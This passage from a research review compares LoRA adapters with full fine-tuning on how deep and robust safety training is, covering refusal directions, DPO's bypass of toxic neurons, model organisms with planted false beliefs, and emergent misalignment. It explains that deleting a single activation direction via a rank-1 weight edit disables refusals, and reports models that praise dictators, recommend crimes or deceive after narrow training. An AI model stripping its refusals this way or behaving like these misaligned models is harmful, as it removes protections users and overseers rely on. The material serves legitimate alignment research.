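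*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes use of shallowness instead of trying to remove it. It uses reinforcement learning to train a model to assess the user's intent and write down a decision to comply or refuse before replying. The KL divergence between the trained and untrained models, both using this format, spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. The change covers more tokens than a stock refusal, but the reply still depends heavily on one short decision. Overwriting that decision made replies safer or less safe, depending on the new decision.

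These methods provide little direct evidence about adapters, because Qi, Lyu, Bach, Ma and their respective colleagues don't mention an adapter when describing them. Lyu and colleagues' learning rate of 0.00002 also suggests full fine-tuning. Bach and colleagues did use rank-32 LoRA, but in a separate test of how well safety survived later training.

Coalson and Hong's LoRA-trained Qwen2.5-14B continued harmful openings at most 5.5% of the time, which is the best hint that adapters can learn deep refusals. The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct continued such openings much more often in the test by Bach and colleagues, but the models and tests differ too much to say how much of that gap came from the LoRA training.

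### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning token by token on the same safety or preference data. Mou and colleagues trained the models needed for this comparison, using both methods and both objectives, but they compared overall scores and the activations at one token per prompt. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* also compares the methods by overall safety and reasoning scores.

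The missing experiment could work like this:

1. Start from a model that follows instructions but has had no safety training. A model that already refuses would make it hard to separate the new training from the old.
2. Train it on the same data with refusal SFT and with DPO, using full fine-tuning and adapters of rank 1, 16 and 256. Tune the learning rate for each and repeat each run with several seeds.
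3. Choose checkpoints that refuse harmful and harmless requests at similar rates.
4. Feed every model the same harmful answers and measure its KL divergence from the starting model at each position. Do the same with harmless answers to see how much of the change is general drift.
5. Let each model continue after 5, 20 and 100 harmful tokens, and have a judge read the whole continuation to see whether the model stops helping.
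6. Repeat the SFT runs with recovery examples added.

Existing methods could make the fourth step more informative. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) averages the KL divergence in both directions over the first 512 positions, and separates the effect of a token's position from that of the token itself. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) ranks tokens by how much their probabilities differ between the aligned and base models. This ranking would help show whether changes late in an answer involve refusals or punctuation.

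The shape of each KL curve matters as well as its height. If one model's divergence falls from 2.0 at the start to 0.2 later, and another's falls from 1.0 to 0.1, the second has changed half as much, but its change is equally concentrated at the start. The fifth step would then show whether the late changes help the model recover.

The runs with recovery examples would be the best test of whether low rank limits depth. With ordinary data, both methods could end up shallow because neither gets much training signal at late positions. Recovery examples supply that signal. If full fine-tuning and a rank-256 adapter then learned to stop harmful answers at token 100, but a well-tuned rank-16 adapter did not, low rank would be the likely cause.

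## Where the change sits inside the network

Alignment can be shallow inside the network as well as across the tokens of an answer. Training might change only the last few layers, or it might add one simple signal that anyone with the weights could delete. A low-rank adapter seems especially likely to add such a signal, because it can change a layer's output in only a few directions. But researchers have also found such signals in models trained without adapters.

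### Activations, layers and directions

A token's activations are the numbers that represent it inside the model. Each layer, or block, uses these numbers to compute an update, which it adds to them. The activations depend on the text, while the weights stay the same for every prompt.

A list of 4,096 activations marks a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction in this space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers, written as a vector r of length 1. The dot product r·x measures how far the activations x extend along r. Researchers can delete the direction by replacing x with

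x − (r·x)r

If x is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), removing the component of x along r leaves (0, 4). Researchers can also push the model along r by replacing x with x + cr, where c sets the strength. The added term cr, called a steering vector, is the same for every text.

### The refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a direction like this for refusal (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*). They ran chat models on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. They repeated this at different layers and token positions and kept the direction that worked best. In thirteen open chat models with up to 72 billion weights, deleting this direction largely stopped refusals of harmful requests, and adding it caused refusals of harmless ones.

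Replacing each matrix W that adds to the activations with W − rrᵀW makes the deletion permanent. This is a rank-1 change to each matrix, so a very small edit can disable refusals however large the update that taught them. The thirteen models were standard releases from developers such as Meta and Google, so adapters are unlikely to have caused the weakness.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) reported that a model can have several directions that control refusal, some of them largely independent of one another. This corrected the earlier idea that refusal has only one direction. Deleting one may be enough to stop refusals, but deleting a different one would also work.

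Coalson and Hong's training method, described earlier, makes refusals less dependent on a single direction. It worked nearly as well with rank-128 adapters as with full fine-tuning, which suggests that an adapter of that size can learn refusals that rely on several directions.

### How DPO avoids toxic text

In another 2024 study, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Andrew Lee and colleagues examined what preference training does to an unwanted ability. They used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million weights, write less toxic text. The feed-forward part of each layer contains thousands of units called neurons. Each neuron compares the incoming activations with a stored pattern and adds a fixed vector to them when they match. Some of these vectors make insults and swear words more likely.

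DPO left those vectors almost unchanged. Instead, small changes elsewhere in the network moved the activations away from the patterns that trigger the toxic neurons. When Lee and colleagues made seven of those neurons respond more strongly, the model became about as toxic as it had been before DPO, so the training had not erased its ability to write toxic text.

The bypass turned out to be more spread out than this account suggested. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025), Yang and colleagues examined four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and found that reduced activation of toxic neurons explained only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. This changes the explanation of how DPO suppresses toxic text, but it does not suggest that DPO erases a model's ability to write it.

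Lee and colleagues changed GPT-2's own weights and the toxic vectors still remained, which weakens the argument that adapters are shallower because the frozen weights keep their harmful abilities. This result fits wider research, summarised in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), finding that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities a model already has.

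### The constant part of an adapter's effect

An adapter can respond differently to every input, but much of what it does may be the same each time. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, tested this by splitting an adapter's output into two parts:

ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ)

Here z is the list of activations entering a weight matrix, and μ is its average over many inputs. The term ΔWμ is constant, while the other term varies with the input and averages to zero.

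Suppose a rank-1 adapter adds 9, 10 and 11 units of the same vector for three inputs. The constant part is the average, 10 units, and the varying part is −1, 0 and 1. The constant part accounts for 99% of the average squared size of the output. If the adapter instead added 0, 0 and 30 units, the constant part would still be 10 units but would account for only 33%.

Gröger and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on 18 models, most of them already instruction-tuned. They then ran each adapted model with only the constant part, and again with the constant part removed. The table shows how much of the improvement over the original model remained in each case.

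| What the adapter learned | Constant part alone | Constant part removed |
|---|---|---|
| Traits, such as answering in a given language or persona | 88% | 33% |
| Transformations, such as returning the last word of the input | 92% | 57% |
| Arbitrary rules, such as a letter cipher | 74% | 26% |
| Knowledge and reasoning tasks | 85% | 61% |

An adapter reduced to its constant part adds a fixed vector at each matrix, whatever the prompt, so it works like a set of steering vectors. Gröger and colleagues also trained such vectors directly, one per layer. On the knowledge and reasoning tasks, the vectors averaged 74.6% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for rank-8 LoRA. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they trained about 43,000 parameters instead of LoRA's 9.2 million.

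A constant vector can still produce different answers to different prompts, because the frozen layers combine it with activations that depend on the prompt. This works only if the model already has the underlying ability. Gröger and colleagues tested this with an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-7B, pretrained on 9 billion tokens. Adapters taught it to write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, while constant vectors worked for only 7 or 8. By 105 billion tokens, the two methods did about equally well.

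Some of the similarity between the activation changes for different inputs would appear with any adapter. On the knowledge and reasoning tasks, the change for each input had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the mean change. But an adapter with random weights scored 0.84, presumably because activations for different inputs are already similar. The removal tests are much better evidence because they measure the effect on behaviour.

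### Whether full fine-tuning is also mostly constant

Gröger and colleagues did not run the removal test on full fine-tuning. They only compared the changes in activations, which looked almost the same as with LoRA. The average cosine was 0.90, and the constant part accounted for 81% of the change, compared with 83% for LoRA. Given the high score for random adapters, this is weak evidence that the two methods work the same way.

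In a closer comparison, Gröger and colleagues removed LoRA's rank limit, so that each adapted matrix could receive any update. They ran the removal test on these full-matrix updates for the traits and transformations. On the traits, the constant part alone kept 69% of the improvement with full-matrix updates and 87% with LoRA. Removing the constant part left 26% of the improvement with full-matrix updates and 39% with LoRA.

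Low rank therefore seems to make a trait somewhat more like a fixed vector. The full-matrix updates also depended on their constant part, but that part did less well alone, so it seems to work more in combination with the rest of the update. These updates differ slightly from full fine-tuning, which can also change other weights, such as the embeddings.

None of the traits was refusal. A constant push suits a model trained to answer in French, which should do so for every prompt, but a model trained to refuse harmful requests has to treat prompts differently, more like the adapter that added 0, 0 and 30 units. In Mou and colleagues' refusal SFT, adapters moved activations more than full fine-tuning did on jailbreaks and less on harmless prompts, which looks less like a constant push.

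A constant vector might still work for refusal if the model can already recognise harmful requests. The vector could make the model more inclined to refuse in general, and the frozen layers could apply that inclination mainly to harmful prompts. This seems plausible for refusal in chat models with some safety training, but less plausible for the careful judgement that long tasks with tools require.

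### Readable traces after LoRA and full fine-tuning

Minder and colleagues looked for constant changes in model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to show an odd or unwanted behaviour so that they can study it. Their method needs only the models from before and after training:

1. Run both models on the beginnings of 10,000 unrelated web texts.
2. At the middle layer, average the difference between their activations at each of the first five token positions.
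3. Translate each average difference into likely words, or add it to the trained model's activations and see what the model writes.

One model had learned false facts about baking cakes, and its differences translated into words such as "Culinary", even though the web texts had nothing to do with cakes. Minder and colleagues gave results like these to an AI agent, which could also ask five questions of the models from before and after training. The agent identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 model organisms. An agent that could only question the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

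Most of these models had been trained with LoRA, so the traces could have been a side effect of low rank. To check, Minder and colleagues retrained three models of 1 to 1.7 billion weights with full fine-tuning. Each learned three false beliefs, about cake baking, the approval of a drug for ALS, and a vote on abortion in Kansas. Both methods left clear traces, and those from full fine-tuning were slightly stronger. In the fully fine-tuned Gemma model, the researchers could decode relevant words from the activations without subtracting the original model's.

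The comparison shows that a trace of this kind can appear without an adapter. But the fully fine-tuned models may have learned the false beliefs more firmly, so the comparison doesn't establish that full fine-tuning generally leaves a stronger trace.

Narrow training data is a better explanation. If every training document is about cake baking, a model can lower its loss by always favoring that subject. Minder and colleagues tested this by resetting the trained model's activations along the trace to the original model's values. All three models they tested got worse at predicting the training documents, and two got better at predicting unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces, but some models then learned the false beliefs less well.

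Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace in the three models that Minder and colleagues checked. Safety training might fall somewhere in between. A dataset of only harmful requests and stock refusals is narrow, so it could leave a strong trace with either method. Refusals mixed into a large, varied dataset should leave a trace that is harder to find.

### Matched behaviour, different readability

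Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, asked how much readability depends on how researchers train a model organism. They trained 61 models, each with about one billion weights and one of three harmless habits: giving false cake-baking tips, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions.

The models with a given habit showed it at similar rates, mostly within six percentage points of one another. This control matters because a stronger habit may be easier to detect. Szablewski and colleagues then tried four ways of reading the habit from the activations, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words.

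Readability still varied widely. SFT on example conversations, SFT on documents and DPO gave different results, and their ranking changed from one habit to another. New training data for the same habit also changed the results. Shuffling the training examples made little difference, so randomness in training doesn't explain the variation.

The habits were hardest to identify when the examples that taught them were mixed into ordinary preference training. For these models, Szablewski and colleagues reran a full round of DPO with up to about 385,000 pairs of answers, less than 2.5% of which taught the habit. The oracle's results led to a correct identification 10.8% of the time, compared with an average of 41.1% across all the trained models.

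Mixing in unrelated data had a less reliable effect than Minder and colleagues had seen. In eight comparisons using the oracle, mixing equal amounts of habit data and unrelated data made the habit harder to read in two cases, made it easier to read in two, and made little difference in four. Ordinary DPO may therefore make a habit hard to read for reasons other than dilution.

According to the paper's appendix, all of these runs used full fine-tuning, so the study provides no direct evidence about adapters. But if the data and objective alone can change readability this much, a small difference between a LoRA model and a fully fine-tuned one means little unless the rest of the training was the same.

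Adapter experiments also suggest that the training objective matters. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) used LoRA for all their own training. They used DPO to train replacements for 80 adapters that other researchers had trained with SFT to follow a hidden decision rule. The SFT models kept only 85.7% of the original model's chat quality score. The DPO models recovered much of that loss, and their written reasoning looked more like the original model's.

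Wang and colleagues also re-examined 19 of the fully fine-tuned models from the *Lottery* study. The logit lens, which translates activations into words by treating them as if they came from the last layer, worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). A habit may therefore be hard to read because the model is damaged rather than because the habit is more deeply embedded.

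### Whether fine-tuning mostly changes the last layers

People often describe fine-tuning as a change to a model's last layers. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) measured activations at seven depths before and after training, in models with 125 million to 6.9 billion weights. The activations changed more at depths closer to the output in 189 of 190 ordinary training runs.

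This could be a side effect of training, which calculates the error at the output and sends it backwards through the network, so later layers may receive larger updates. Billa controlled for this by rescaling the updates so that every layer's weights changed by 0.1% of their size at each step. If larger updates were the only cause, the pattern should disappear.

The table shows the results for ordinary next-token prediction. A positive slope means that activations changed more in layers closer to the output, and a slope of zero means there was no overall trend across layers.

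| Model | Weights | Slope, ordinary training | Slope, equal-sized updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 125 million | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| CodeGen | 350 million | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 0.174 | 0.265 |

Larger updates in the later layers fully explain the pattern in the small Pythia model, but not in the others. With equal-sized updates, the larger model had the smaller slope in OPT but the larger slope in Pythia, so there is no simple rule for predicting how a new model will behave.

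Even with equal-sized updates, a positive slope doesn't prove that the late layers contributed most to the change. Activations at a late layer include the effects of all changes in earlier layers, so a small change in layer 3 can grow as it passes through the network and look largest at the end.

Billa also ran the same training with rank-8 adapters. The next table compares them with full fine-tuning, again for next-token prediction. The values measure how much the activations changed, from 0 (no change) to about 1.41 (almost nothing in common).

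| Model | 60% of the way through, full | 60% of the way through, LoRA | Final layer, full | Final layer, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million | 0.121 | 0.032 | 0.285 | 0.203 |
| OPT, 125 million | 0.057 | 0.011 | 0.285 | 0.236 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.095 | 0.040 | 0.813 | 0.574 |

LoRA changed the activations less than full fine-tuning did, both in the middle of the network and at the end, and the difference was proportionally larger in the middle. In Pythia, LoRA changed them about a quarter as much as full fine-tuning in the middle and 71% as much at the end. This looks like evidence that LoRA's effect is more concentrated near the output.

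But both methods used the same learning rate, 0.00002, and LoRA usually needs a rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. The adapters may have been undertrained, and a full fine-tuning run that stopped early might have had the same profile. Billa's experiments also did not include instruction tuning or preference training, so a safety adapter could have a different profile.

The layers that change most are not always the best place for an adapter. Billa put adapters only in those layers of BERT, a small model that fills in missing words, while keeping the number of trained parameters about the same. On the task tested, these adapters did worse than adapters in randomly chosen layers, and adapters spread over all the layers did best. Safety training can also work when the adapted layers are away from the output. In Xue and Mirzasoleiman's reasoning model, adapting only a middle group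 of layers was enough for good results.

### From location to robustness

If a model has a direction whose removal switches off refusals, anyone with the weights can delete it without further training, whatever method produced the refusals. The evidence for this weakness comes mostly from ordinary chat models, so it does not show that adapters are more vulnerable.

Failing to find such a direction is weak evidence of safety, because a search with one tool at one layer could easily miss it. When Minder and colleagues tried different layers in two small models, translating the differences into words worked best at the last layer, while steering worked best in the middle. The result also depends on how researchers look for the direction. On the traits that Gröger and colleagues studied, trained steering vectors produced the behaviour 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the best of three common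 ways to extract a vector from activations.

Resistance to later fine-tuning is a separate matter. New training changes whatever lowers the new loss, which may or may not include the direction behind the old behaviour. A behaviour that depends on one direction could survive a lot of unrelated training that leaves that direction unchanged, while one spread across the whole network could fade sooner if the new training changes everything a little.

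Gröger and colleagues found that the constant vectors for their nine trained behaviours typically kept at least 90% of their effect when rotated by up to 34 degrees. For the four traits, the limit was only 13 degrees when the vectors were rotated towards another trait's vector. If refusal works similarly, training the model towards a competing behaviour, such as complying with every request, should weaken refusal more than unrelated training that changes the activations by the same amount.

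A removal test on refusals would be more informative than further maps of where the change sits. Researchers could train refusals with LoRA and with full-matrix updates, match the models on harmful and harmless requests, remove the constant part of each update, and count the refusals that remain. If the LoRA models lost many more refusals, their refusals would be easier to cancel with a fixed vector. Researchers would still need to train the same models further to learn which refusals last longer.

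## How broadly the trained behaviour spreads

Training on a narrow set of examples can teach a model only a narrow skill or change its behaviour almost everywhere. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, so insecure code alone can't explain it.

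Emergent misalignment is a good test of breadth because researchers can measure the narrow skill with coding requests and the spread with unrelated questions. If LoRA produced narrower changes than full fine-tuning, a model trained on insecure code through an adapter should give fewer misaligned answers to the unrelated questions.

The first experiments on emergent misalignment could not test whether LoRA changes how broadly the trained behaviour spreads. *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, written by the researchers who ran them, reports that all their open models were trained with LoRA and lists full fine-tuning as an open question. The researchers also assumed that OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which they used for GPT-4o, trains only a small set of parameters.

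### LoRA and full fine-tuning on insecure code

In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) ran the comparison on Qwen2.5-32B, using SFT on the same 6,000 examples. They asked each trained model eight open-ended questions, none about code, and had another model score the answers for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. They counted an answer as broadly misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

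Misalignment spread more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. On the instruction-tuned model, rank-32 LoRA gave 3.41% misaligned answers and full fine-tuning gave 0.34%. On the pretrained model, the rates were 1.84% and 0.06%. Both LoRA models were clearly more misaligned than matching models trained on secure code, while the fully fine-tuned models were not. The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning held across four training seeds.

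The fully fine-tuned model did learn to write insecure code, with the share rising from 3.1% early in training to 13.9% at a later checkpoint, while broad misalignment never passed 0.75%. Drake and Eberstadt also tried three learning rates and up to three passes through the data, but at most 1.6% of the coherent prose answers were misaligned.

A separate series used adapters of different ranks. The third column excludes answers written as code, which became more common as the rank rose.

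| Rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Insecure-code rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

The rank-1 adapter produced the most misaligned answers and hardly any insecure code. The rank-32 adapter wrote insecure code at the same rate but gave half as many misaligned answers, so the rate of insecure code doesn't explain the difference in misalignment.

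Part of the trend could come from the strength of training rather than the rank. Drake and Eberstadt used rank-stabilised LoRA, which multiplies BA by α/√r instead of α/r. With α and the learning rate fixed, Chen and colleagues' formula implies that one training step changes a layer's output eight times as much at rank 64 as at rank 1. Other researchers change several settings along with the rank. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) used α = 256 and a learning rate of 0.00002 for its rank-1 adapter, but α = 64 and half that learning rate for rank 32.

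### The persona direction

Drake and Eberstadt also looked for the change inside the model. They extracted a direction from misaligned and aligned answers, using a method similar to the one Arditi and colleagues used for refusal. They call it the persona direction because earlier work linked emergent misalignment to a villainous character that the model can already imitate.

They then measured how training had changed each model's average activations on a fixed set of texts, and computed the cosine between that change and the persona direction. The cosine is positive if training moved the model towards the persona and negative if it moved the model away.

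| Training on insecure code | Cosine with the persona direction |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 |

Random directions gave cosines near zero. The LoRA values shrank but stayed positive, so the change of sign under full fine-tuning suggests that it is not just LoRA with a very high rank.

These cosines are small, though. Squaring them gives the share of the movement that lies along the persona direction, about 3% at rank 1 and 1% under full fine-tuning. The comparison may also favour LoRA, because Drake and Eberstadt built that direction from misaligned LoRA models.

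The negative shift seems to be a general effect of full fine-tuning on code with this model, since secure code moved the model away from the persona almost as much as insecure code did (an average of −0.065 over four seeds, against −0.073 for insecure code). The positive shift under LoRA is more informative because it appeared with insecure code but not with secure code.

There is better evidence that the direction affects behaviour. Adding it to a model that shared only the same pretraining raised misaligned answers to 2.83%, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. Drake and Eberstadt tested removal on a model trained on bad medical advice, which had more misalignment to remove. Deleting that model's own persona direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from about 21% to 10%, while deleting a random direction left it at about 22%. Deleting the insecure-code model's direction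 instead did not help, so different data can lead to different persona directions.

### Where the rank effect disappears

The rank effect did not appear in smaller models. Drake and Eberstadt repeated the series on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, and misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, with no peak at the lowest ranks. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, also found little effect from insecure code at 14 billion parameters. Models trained on it gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the harmless security-course version.

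Full fine-tuning doesn't reliably keep bad behaviour narrow either. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, 22.12% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 1.00% after training on good medical advice. The 7-billion-parameter model reached about 24% with bad advice. Both bad-advice rates are more than twice the highest rate they saw from LoRA on insecure code (10.4%, at rank 1), so the choice of data can matter more than the method.

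All the main results come from one model family. In Gemma-2-27B, training on insecure code roughly doubled the amount of insecure code the model wrote, but broad misalignment rose only from 0.5% to 1.7%, which could be due to chance. The main comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning used several seeds, but the rank series used one seed per rank, as did many of the later tests of the mechanism.

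In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI report that GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after they trained it on insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt describe this training as full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on insecure code had almost no broad effect on Qwen2.5-32B, so a developer can't assume that it will keep the behaviour narrow in a new model.

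Low misalignment rates also depend heavily on the test. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026) trained eight models on thirteen datasets and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Models with nearly the same overall rate often misbehaved in different ways. LoRA and full fine-tuning could therefore produce the same misalignment rate on the usual eight questions but different behaviour.

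### Why a smaller update might spread further

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity for a dedicated solution to the narrow task. It can lower the loss more easily by strengthening a character the model already has, one who would write insecure code. The model then answers other questions as that character too, so the behaviour spreads. Full fine-tuning can build a separate way to write insecure code without relying on the character.

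They tested this by measuring how the loss changes when activations move along the persona direction. Before training, moving the 32-billion-parameter model towards the persona lowered its loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52. After full fine-tuning, the slope was −0.004, so the same move barely changed the loss. But secure code had a slope of −0.37 before training, even though training on it with LoRA did not make the model misaligned. Much of the initial slope for insecure code must therefore reflect something other than misalignment.

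Blocking the shortcut by deleting the persona direction also reduced the spread. When Drake and Eberstadt did this throughout rank-32 training, 2.0% of coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they deleted a random direction. Presenting the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise had a larger effect, reducing misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero.

The first of these tests supports the idea of a shortcut but not the claim that the adapter lacks capacity. With the persona direction blocked, the rank-32 adapter still learned most of the narrow skill, so it evidently had the capacity for another solution. Its insecure-code rate was 8.0%, compared with 10.4% in the control.

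Parameter counts support the same conclusion. A rank-1 adapter on all the linear layers of this model has about 8 million parameters. Even if the 6,000 example answers averaged 500 tokens, they would contain 3 million tokens in total, so rank 1 would still satisfy the rule of thumb from Thinking Machines. A low-rank adapter may still be unable to make the particular changes that a narrow solution needs. A simpler explanation is that the broad solution is easier to find, and that extra rank makes the narrow one easier to find too.

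Nadaf provides stronger evidence that the broad trait exists before fine-tuning. He had the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as careful. The differences in activations between the two readings overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects. Deleting this small set of directions during adapter training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while deleting random directions changed nothing. But deleting the small set also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so in that case the model seems to have had no separate narrow solution available.

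Bad medical advice needs a different explanation, because training on it causes broad misalignment even when every weight can change. Drake and Eberstadt propose that such advice is already close to the broad persona, so learning it leads to broad misalignment under any training method. They found that the persona affected the loss more for data that spread further. After full fine-tuning, the size of this effect, measured as a slope, and the misalignment rate were 0.004 and 0.1% for insecure code, 0.106 and 6.4% for advice on extreme sports, 0.130 and 13.9% for financial advice, and 0.150 and 21.7% for medical advice. Four datasets would line up this way by chance one time in 24, so the pattern is promising but not yet established.

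The process is poorly understood. In a related experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model, steering activations away from the persona during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised misalignment from about 24% to 50%, in all three seeds. Drake and Eberstadt think the training compensated by strengthening the persona. By contrast, blocking the same kind of direction had reduced misalignment in the insecure-code adapter.

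Several results would count against the explanation based on limited room:

- LoRA and full fine-tuning spread misalignment equally once researchers tune both learning rates and match the models on how much insecure code they write.
- A rank-1 adapter learns insecure code just as well with the persona direction blocked.
- A new dataset has a large persona slope but does not spread under full fine-tuning, or has a slope near zero and spreads widely.

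The last test matters most for applying the theory to other models. Drake and Eberstadt explain GPT-4o's behaviour by supposing that insecure code is closer to the model's broad persona, but they could not measure this closeness. The theory can fit almost any result unless researchers measure closeness before they see how far the behaviour spreads.

### Other comparisons of rank and method

An earlier experiment at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, reported in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025), started from much the same idea. Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model from the same family, using adapters at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds per rank. He predicted that adapters with very low ranks would learn too little to change the model much, those with middle ranks would rely on a misaligned character, and those with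 high ranks would learn the task itself.

On average, misalignment was low at the lowest ranks, peaked at a rank of about 50 and then fell. The loss on unseen insecure code kept falling as the rank rose. But the misalignment rate was only about 2%, and two of the questions produced most of the effect. Misalignment also remained above zero at high ranks, which limited adapter capacity can't easily explain. To save memory, Cundy stored the frozen weights at four-bit precision for ranks above 192, so those runs differed from the others in precision as well as rank. He could not run full fine-tuning.

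Both studies found less misalignment at high ranks than at the peak, but their results differ at low ranks. Drake and Eberstadt saw the most misalignment at rank 1, while Cundy saw little at the lowest ranks. The coding model or the training settings might explain the difference. The difference also shows that the limited-room theory is rather flexible, since it could predict a peak at rank 1 or at rank 50, depending on how much room an adapter needs to strengthen the character.

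Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters by training them on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They used adapters for the larger models and also showed the effect with full fine-tuning in models of up to 14 billion parameters. A single rank-1 adapter was enough in some of their experiments. These results agree with Drake and Eberstadt's finding that behaviour learned from openly harmful advice spreads under full fine-tuning, and with their view that it should spread under either method. The results do not test the large difference between methods that Drake and Eberstadt found with insecure code, because the experiments included no full fine-tuning at 32 billion parameters.

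In a later paper, Soligo and colleagues compared the two methods on 14-billion-parameter models, again with openly harmful text. They argue that broad misalignment is a lower-loss solution than misbehaviour confined to the training subject. If so, training could produce the broad solution even in a model with ample capacity for the narrow one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) offer some support in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They tried several learning schedules on one narrow dataset but found no convincing case of a model that fitted the data at least as well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

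These experiments give little reason to expect LoRA to make trained behaviour narrower. Training on openly harmful advice spread the behaviour under both methods, and training one 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code spread it much more under LoRA. This fits the finding by Gröger and colleagues that adapters produce traits largely through a constant push, which would affect many kinds of prompts.

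The rank-1 adapter changed the model's character while barely teaching it to write insecure code, so wider spread does not mean that the model has learned the training task more thoroughly. If wanted behaviours worked the same way, a small adapter might make a model generally more honest without teaching it how to handle difficult cases. A behaviour that relies on an existing persona might also be easier to remove, since one direction could control much of it.

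### Whether good behaviour spreads too

Wanted behaviour can also spread from narrow data. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Mistral-7B that had learned to be helpful but not safe. It gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. They then trained it using SFT with LoRA on 500 safety examples from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts, and 500 ordinary helpful examples. On a broad set of requests, even the least successful of the resulting models had a harmful-answer rate about 56 percentage points lower.

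The improvement extended to categories removed from the training data, such as weapons. A general habit of refusing could produce much of this result, but the models also learned more specific values from the narrow safety examples. Those trained on safety answers written from a consequentialist viewpoint, which judges acts by their outcomes, agreed more with utilitarian statements, while those trained on rule-based answers agreed more with statements about moral duties.

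In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on misaligned examples from three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment spread more easily to a new subject than to a new task. But when they trained the misaligned models on good examples, most combinations of subject and task brought misalignment close to zero everywhere, possibly because the models had been well behaved before the experiment and the good examples only had to restore their earlier behaviour.

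Good behaviour trained with reinforcement learning can also spread widely. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers mixed a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into ordinary reinforcement learning. The model beat a baseline with equal training compute on 44 of 53 tests. Training on good behaviour in health conversations alone also reduced deception and cheating on tasks outside health. The researchers did not compare adapters with full fine-tuning.

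Earlier training can determine which broad lesson a model learns from narrow examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values the models were meant to have, then gave them identical alignment training. Models trained on documents about different values generalised differently. A fair comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning therefore has to start both from exactly the same model.

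The results on preference data are much less encouraging. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) used LoRA to train models to be honest when honesty conflicted with a business goal. In one model, deception on new situations fell from 21% to 18% after SFT and to 17% after DPO. The uncertainty was much larger than the change, with the interval for DPO running from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 12. With only two seeds and modest amounts of data, the experiment can't show whether honesty fails to spread or the training was too weak.

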